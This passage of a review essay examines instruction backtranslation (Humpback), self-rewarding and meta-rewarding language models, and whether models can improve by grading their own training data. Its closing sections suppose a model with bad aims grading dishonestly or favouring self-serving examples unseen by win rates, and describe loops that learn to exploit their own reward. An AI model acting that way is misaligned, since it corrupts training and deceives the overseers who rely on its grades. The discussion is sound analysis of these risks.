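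This version keeps Humpback's human-written answers and its grading step. A separate 3.8B judge model scores each pair from 1 to 5, and the team keeps those with a 4 or higher. It is no longer self-alignment, because a 70B instruction-tuned Llama produced the examples used to train the smaller models on their tasks. Using real queries makes sense given the earlier finding that users' instructions work better than backtranslated ones.

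Patel and colleagues also used the pairs much earlier, to pre-train 1.8B-parameter models from scratch on about 300 billion tokens of instructions and answers. This gave a score of 33.0% on MixEval, a mixture of academic tests, compared with 24.0% for the same amount of raw text. The raw-text model is a weak baseline because it had not been trained to answer questions. However, another method that turns documents into questions and answers reached only 27.1%, so the pairs themselves seem better. The models are far smaller than Humpback, and Patel and colleagues concede that ordinary pre-training probably produces models that are better at predicting text.

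### Does more web text help?

Li and colleagues expected larger collections of web text to bring further gains. Follow-up studies found smaller gains than Humpback's own curve would suggest. When Chen, Guan and colleagues increased REInstruct's web pairs from 8,000 to 16,000 to 32,000, its win rate rose from 63.78% to 64.75% to 65.41%. That is less than a point per doubling, while the curve fitted to Humpback's data implies at least two. In the back-and-forth experiments, doubling the rewritten data to 51,200 pairs raised the ordinary win rate by 1.5 points but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 17.90% to 16.68%.

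Zheng and colleagues varied Kun's training data from 9,000 to 360,000 pairs. Scores on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, stayed between about 72% and 74%. On CMMLU, a similar benchmark, the score rose from 24.5% to 46.6% when the model had to write out its answer, but it hardly changed under the other scoring method. The extra data may mostly have taught the model to answer in the expected format. The rows for 9,000 and 100,000 pairs are identical on all four measures, which looks like a mistake, so the figures need some caution.

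There is a difference between adding new material and generating more from the same material. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Generating More Help?*, separated the two using maths and physics questions. A teacher model answered each question several times, and a smaller model trained on the correct answers. With the questions and the teacher fixed, the smaller model's accuracy roughly followed

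*P(r) = P∞ − A r^(−α)*

where *r* is the number of answers per question, *P∞* is a ceiling set by the questions and the teacher, and *A* and *α* are positive constants. The reasoning behind the formula is that each answer has some chance *q* of showing a particular skill, so the chance of missing that skill after *r* answers is *(1 − q)^r*. Common skills turn up almost at once. After that, progress depends on rare ones, and each further answer helps less.

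Guo and colleagues then compared using more questions with using more answers per question, keeping the total number of training examples the same. In physics, using the full set of questions was best at every size. In maths, the choice made little difference when the total was small, but using more questions worked better as it grew. Adding questions that a model had derived from the existing ones worked less well than adding answers to the original questions.

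This suggests that new passages should help instruction backtranslation more than extra instructions for old ones, which is the direction Li and colleagues expected. The evidence is indirect because the experiments used exam-style questions and a strong teacher instead of web text.

New passages also repeat familiar kinds of request. Patel and colleagues found that the number of different templates used in FineInstructions grew roughly as the number of documents to the power 0.24. Ten times as many documents would therefore yield only about 1.7 times as many kinds of instruction, though each document could still add new facts.

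## Can a model keep improving by judging its own training data?

In published experiments, models have improved for a few rounds by training on data they graded themselves, but in most cases the gains then slowed or reversed. Humpback is the simplest example because its second round changed only the grader, from M0 to M1.

### How well Humpback's graders chose

Li and colleagues tested the graders on 250 pairs that one of them had labelled as high or low quality. A fifth of the pairs, about 50, were good. Precision is the share of selected pairs that are good, and recall is the share of good pairs that the grader selects. M0 had a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.09. M1 reached 0.52 and 0.44, and GPT-4, included for comparison, reached 0.88 and 0.92. In approximate counts:

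| Grader | Pairs selected | Good pairs among them | Good pairs in a random selection of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 10 | 4 or 5 | 2 |
| M1 | 42 | 22 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 52 | 46 | 10 |

M0 missed about 90% of the good pairs, and more than half of the pairs it selected were bad. It may have done no better than chance, since ten pairs picked at random would include at least four good ones about 12% of the time. M1's result is far too good to be explained by chance.

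A weak grader can still help when candidates are plentiful. If a fifth of Humpback's 502,133 candidates were good, as in the test, M0 would select only about 9,000 of the roughly 100,000 good pairs. That is still nearly three times the size of the seed data, and 44% of the selected pairs would be good, compared with 20% of all candidates. Precision matters more than finding every good pair, because web text is abundant and the model trains on every bad pair that gets through.

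M1 selected about 17% of the test pairs but only 8% of the full pool, so the full pool was probably lower in quality, and M1's precision on it may have been lower too.

### Did better grading make a better model?

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7B LLaMA on 100 pairs from each grader's selection. The win rate was 35.71% with M0's pairs, 37.70% with M1's and 41.04% with GPT-4's. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so M1's lead over M0 could easily be chance, and so could GPT-4's. The test also didn't measure any benefit from M1's much higher recall, because every model was trained on the same number of pairs.

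M1 was clearly the better grader, but there is hardly any evidence that its grading produced a better model. The team also ran only two rounds, too few to tell whether more would have helped.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan and colleagues, who include Xian Li and Jason Weston from the Humpback team, replaced the web passages with the model's own answers. Their procedure has five steps:

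1. The team fine-tunes the 70B Llama 2 on 3,200 Open Assistant pairs, chosen as for Humpback, and on 1,630 examples of grading.
2. A separate model, Llama 2 Chat 70B, writes new prompts.
3. The fine-tuned model writes four answers to each prompt and grades each answer three times.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades form a pair, unless they tie.
5. The model trains on these pairs, and the new model repeats the process from step 3 with more prompts.

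The grading examples depend on people, because the team had a model grade Open Assistant replies and kept only the gradings that ranked the replies as the volunteers had.

Step 5 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *a* and a rejected answer *b*, it minimises

*−log σ(β [log (π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) − log (π(b|x) / π₀(b|x))])*

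Here *π* is the model in training, *π₀* is a frozen copy of it from before the round, *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the frozen copy. Humpback, by contrast, learned only by imitating good examples.

| Stage | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) | Mean answer length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings (%) |
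|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and grading data only | 9.94 | 1,092 | 78.7 |
| After one round of DPO | 15.38 | 1,552 | 80.4 |
| After two rounds of DPO | 20.44 | 2,552 | 81.7 |

Yuan and colleagues count these as three iterations, but the first involves no self-generated answers. The model from that iteration scored 9.94%, almost the same as the 10.12% for Humpback 70B, which used the same base model and was trained on its seed data plus about 42,000 web pairs. The two teams' training settings differed, but the comparison suggests that the web pairs added little on this benchmark.

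The win rate doubled over the two rounds of DPO, but it is not corrected for length, and the answers also became more than twice as long. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the authors also preferred the later models' answers.

The model did not improve on AlpacaEval's questions in mathematics and logical reasoning. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and they expect the improvement to level off in realistic settings.

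They also tried a method closer to Humpback's, adding 11,254 of the model's own answers, all graded 5, to the seed data and fine-tuning on the mixture. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the seed-trained model and lost 30%. Imitating top-graded examples had worked for Humpback, where people had written the answers, but it didn't help here. This suggests that much of Humpback's gain came from the human text.

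### The old rubric and the new one

Yuan and colleagues first tried grading with Humpback's rubric, but it worked badly. They report in an appendix that a model trained on only the 3,200 seed pairs ordered two replies as the volunteers had 26.6% of the time with Humpback's rubric and 65.1% of the time with their new one. Ties may explain some of the low figure, but the old rubric's grades also correlated slightly negatively with the human rankings.

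The new rubric covers much the same qualities but adds up points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Yuan and colleagues think the old format, a choice among five descriptions, made it hard for the model to consider each quality separately. Another likely reason is that the old rubric separates a 3 from a 4 mainly by whether the reply is written in an assistant's voice, and nearly all of these replies already were.

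The old rubric clearly predicted poorly which of two assistant replies people would prefer. Humpback's grading of web pages wasn't necessarily as poor, because picking usable passages out of a mixed pool is a different task, and M1 did it much better than chance.

### Why the gains slow down

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that gains from self-rewarding slow down because each round trains the model to answer better but not to grade better. In a rerun of self-rewarding with the 8B Llama 3 Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 30.4% to 34.9% in the third round but only to 35.5% in the fourth. The paper proposes that the model also compare two of its own gradings of the same answer and train on the better one. This raised the win rate after four rounds to 39.4%.

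The model soon developed a bias in its new role too. When two gradings had different scores, it chose the higher one 63% of the time at first and 98% after one round of training. The average grade it gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The team trained the judge in only the first two of the four rounds.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, point to the answers instead. As the model improves, its worst answers improve too, so the preferred and rejected answers become more alike. In their rerun with the 8B Llama 3.1, the gap in quality between them shrank ninefold. This weakens DPO, because the direction of each update depends on

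*∇ log π(a|x) − ∇ log π(b|x)*

where *∇* is the gradient, the change in the model's parameters that would most quickly make an answer more likely. If *a* and *b* are nearly the same, the two gradients nearly cancel and the model learns almost nothing.

Their remedy takes rejected answers from the original model when they are worse, and preferred answers from a temporary, further-trained model when they are better. After two rounds, the win rate was 29.4%, compared with 19.7% after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, which used about as much computation. The advantage remained after correcting for length (27.9% against 19.9%). But the loop still relied on outside help, because the team had used GPT-4o to produce the examples that taught the model to grade. Replacing the model's own grades with those of a separate 13B judge also improved both methods.

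A third diagnosis is that the grades are unreliable from the start. A model trained with DPO contains a second, implicit grader, because the ratio *π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)* measures how much more likely training has made an answer *y*. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared this implicit grader with the grades that the 7B Mistral gave when prompted. The two disagreed about which answer was better in about half of the pairs, the rate expected by chance.

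When Zhou and colleagues ran self-rewarding on the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, the ordinary win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4% over three rounds. The length-controlled win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell back to 24.0%, while the answers grew from about 1,550 to 2,870 characters. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from longer answers. Longer answers may also explain some of the original self-rewarding gains, for which there are no length-controlled scores.

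Their remedy trains the two graders to agree and uses only the pairs they agree on. It raised a weaker model's length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 24.9%. Agreement was associated with higher accuracy on a separate test of human-labelled preferences, although two graders inside one model can still make the same mistake.

### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give the first mathematical guarantees for this kind of loop. They replace the rubric with a simpler reward, the log-probability that the model itself assigns to an answer. Their main theorem limits how often the final model gives its own most likely answer a probability of 1 − *δ* or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, that share of prompts is at most on the order of

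*(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]*

where *n* is the number of examples per round and *T* the number of rounds. The starting model's uncertainty is *κ₀*, the average of 1 divided by the probability of its top answer. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with more rounds, which Fu and colleagues interpret as the loop overcoming a poor start.

The theorem has three main assumptions. The best model for the training objective must be among those that training can reach. The model's top answer must have a probability of at least *c* for every prompt in every round. It must also always beat the runner-up by a margin *γ*. The assumption about *c* is hard to meet for long answers, because even the most likely exact wording of a full page has a tiny probability.

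It also weakens the result about a poor start. Because *c* also covers the starting model, *κ₀* cannot exceed 1/*c*. The term that shrinks with extra rounds is never larger than the one that remains, so those rounds can at most halve the bound.

The larger problem is that the theorem measures consistency rather than quality. If a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia with 60% probability, this reward raises that probability. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim to fit any external preference. Their result explains how a model can become more consistent, which is useful only if its most likely answers were already good.

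### Loops that use outside text

Humpback's loop used text that people had written, while self-rewarding takes in nothing from outside except its prompts. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much outside text matters. The team, which again includes Li and Weston, has one model play two roles. As the Challenger, it reads a document and writes a question whose answer is in the text. As the Reasoner, it answers without seeing the document. The Reasoner is rewarded for matching the document's answer, and the Challenger's reward is highest when the Reasoner succeeds half the time.

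This resembles instruction backtranslation, but Humpback's backward model wrote its instructions only once, whereas the Challenger keeps writing harder questions as the model improves.

With the 4B Qwen3, the average score on maths and reasoning tests was 35.8% before training, 40.7% after training without documents and 43.9% after training with them. Documents helped, but more than half of the gain came without them. The stronger argument for outside text is that a closed loop can get worse over longer runs. Liu and colleagues report that R-Zero, a closed loop, began to do so after three or four rounds, as the accuracy of its self-made answers fell from 79% to 63%. Answers taken from documents don't become less accurate as the model trains, though they may be wrong to begin with.

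Training can still fail when the judge is reliable. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained models on programming problems and checked each solution automatically. In one run, a 7B model went from solving 25% of problems at the first attempt to 81% within 50 steps, then dropped to almost zero by step 200. Shorter runs with several random seeds showed the same rise and fall. Lin argues that too much optimisation narrowed the model to a few brittle patterns that had earned rewards, and that a bad judge was not the cause.

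Two 2026 overviews reach similar conclusions. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* describes loops in which a model rewards its own majority answer, improves for a while, then learns to exploit the reward and suddenly collapses. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* concludes that current self-improvement "consistently saturates". The experiments above fit this conclusion, but most used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weaker evidence about much larger models.

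### The argument for self-improving alignment data

Humpback suggests a way for alignment data to keep getting better. A model picks out examples that are better than what it could write, trains on them, becomes a better grader and picks better examples the next time. This depends on three premises:

1. Grading an answer is easier than writing one.
2. Models that follow instructions better also grade better.
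3. The rubric captures what people want.

One argument for self-judging is that **grading is easier than writing**. Humpback's results support this, since selecting pairs with M1 more than doubled the share of good ones compared with random selection, and training on the curated data worked where training on the raw pool did not. The strongest objection is that graders often lack the ability they need. A model that can't work out a jogger's average speed will also struggle to spot a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues found that prompted Mistral judges chose the answer people preferred only about 50% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

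If a grader's errors are random, it only has to beat chance, because the errors average out over thousands of examples. The 70B judge appears to meet that standard, since it agreed with human rankings about 80% of the time. But a consistent preference for long answers does not average out, and each round of training strengthens it. Large models seem able to judge relevance and clarity well enough to improve their own training data, but it is doubtful that they can judge correctness that well.

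**Better models grade better.** M1 found about five times as many good pairs as M0, and GPT-4 did far better than either. In the self-rewarding loop, though, self-training improved grading only slightly. Agreement with human rankings rose by 13.6 points when Yuan and colleagues added grading examples drawn from human rankings. Two rounds of self-training added only 3 points. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, agreement with people improved at first, but the gain did not last through the later rounds.

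Using a separate judge has had mixed results. The 13B judge helped in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but in the first round of Meta-Rewarding, a 34B reward model did worse than self-judging, perhaps because it favored long answers. With an outside judge, the model is also no longer improving on its own. More capable models grade better, but there is little evidence that a model can become a much better grader by training on its own grades.

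The rubric Humpback uses to grade its training data must capture some of what people want, because human raters preferred Humpback to competing models. But the rubric does not cover whether an answer is true, and it matched human rankings poorly when Yuan and colleagues tested it. More rounds of grading and training cannot fix this, because they only make the model better at earning high grades, including for answers that are fluent and wrong.

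The best reply is that people can easily rewrite a rubric. Yuan and colleagues' new rubric more than doubled agreement with human rankings without extra training. But they could tell it was better only because they had human rankings to compare it with. This is the weakest of the three premises, since someone outside the loop has to notice what the rubric leaves out.

### Following instructions and having good aims

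All of this evidence concerns how well models answer prompts, and none of it tests whether they have safe or good aims, which "alignment" often also refers to. A model that follows instructions better may also follow harmful ones better. Humpback's only safety check used 30 prompts, and Yuan and colleagues list safety evaluation as future work. They suggest, but did not test, that the model could also grade answers for safety and that later rounds might then catch harder cases.

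*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* calls self-improvement without human feedback a promising route to "super alignment", the problem of controlling systems whose actions people can't judge. The experiments don't support this, because they measure chat quality on tasks that people and GPT-4 can judge. A model with bad aims might grade dishonestly or prefer examples that suited those aims, and its win rate would not necessarily reveal either.

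Humpback's design offers some protection against a flaw in the model's aims, because its grader could only choose among passages that people had written, and anyone could read the selection before training. In a self-rewarding loop, the model writes the answers as well as grading them, so a flaw could affect both the answers and the grades.
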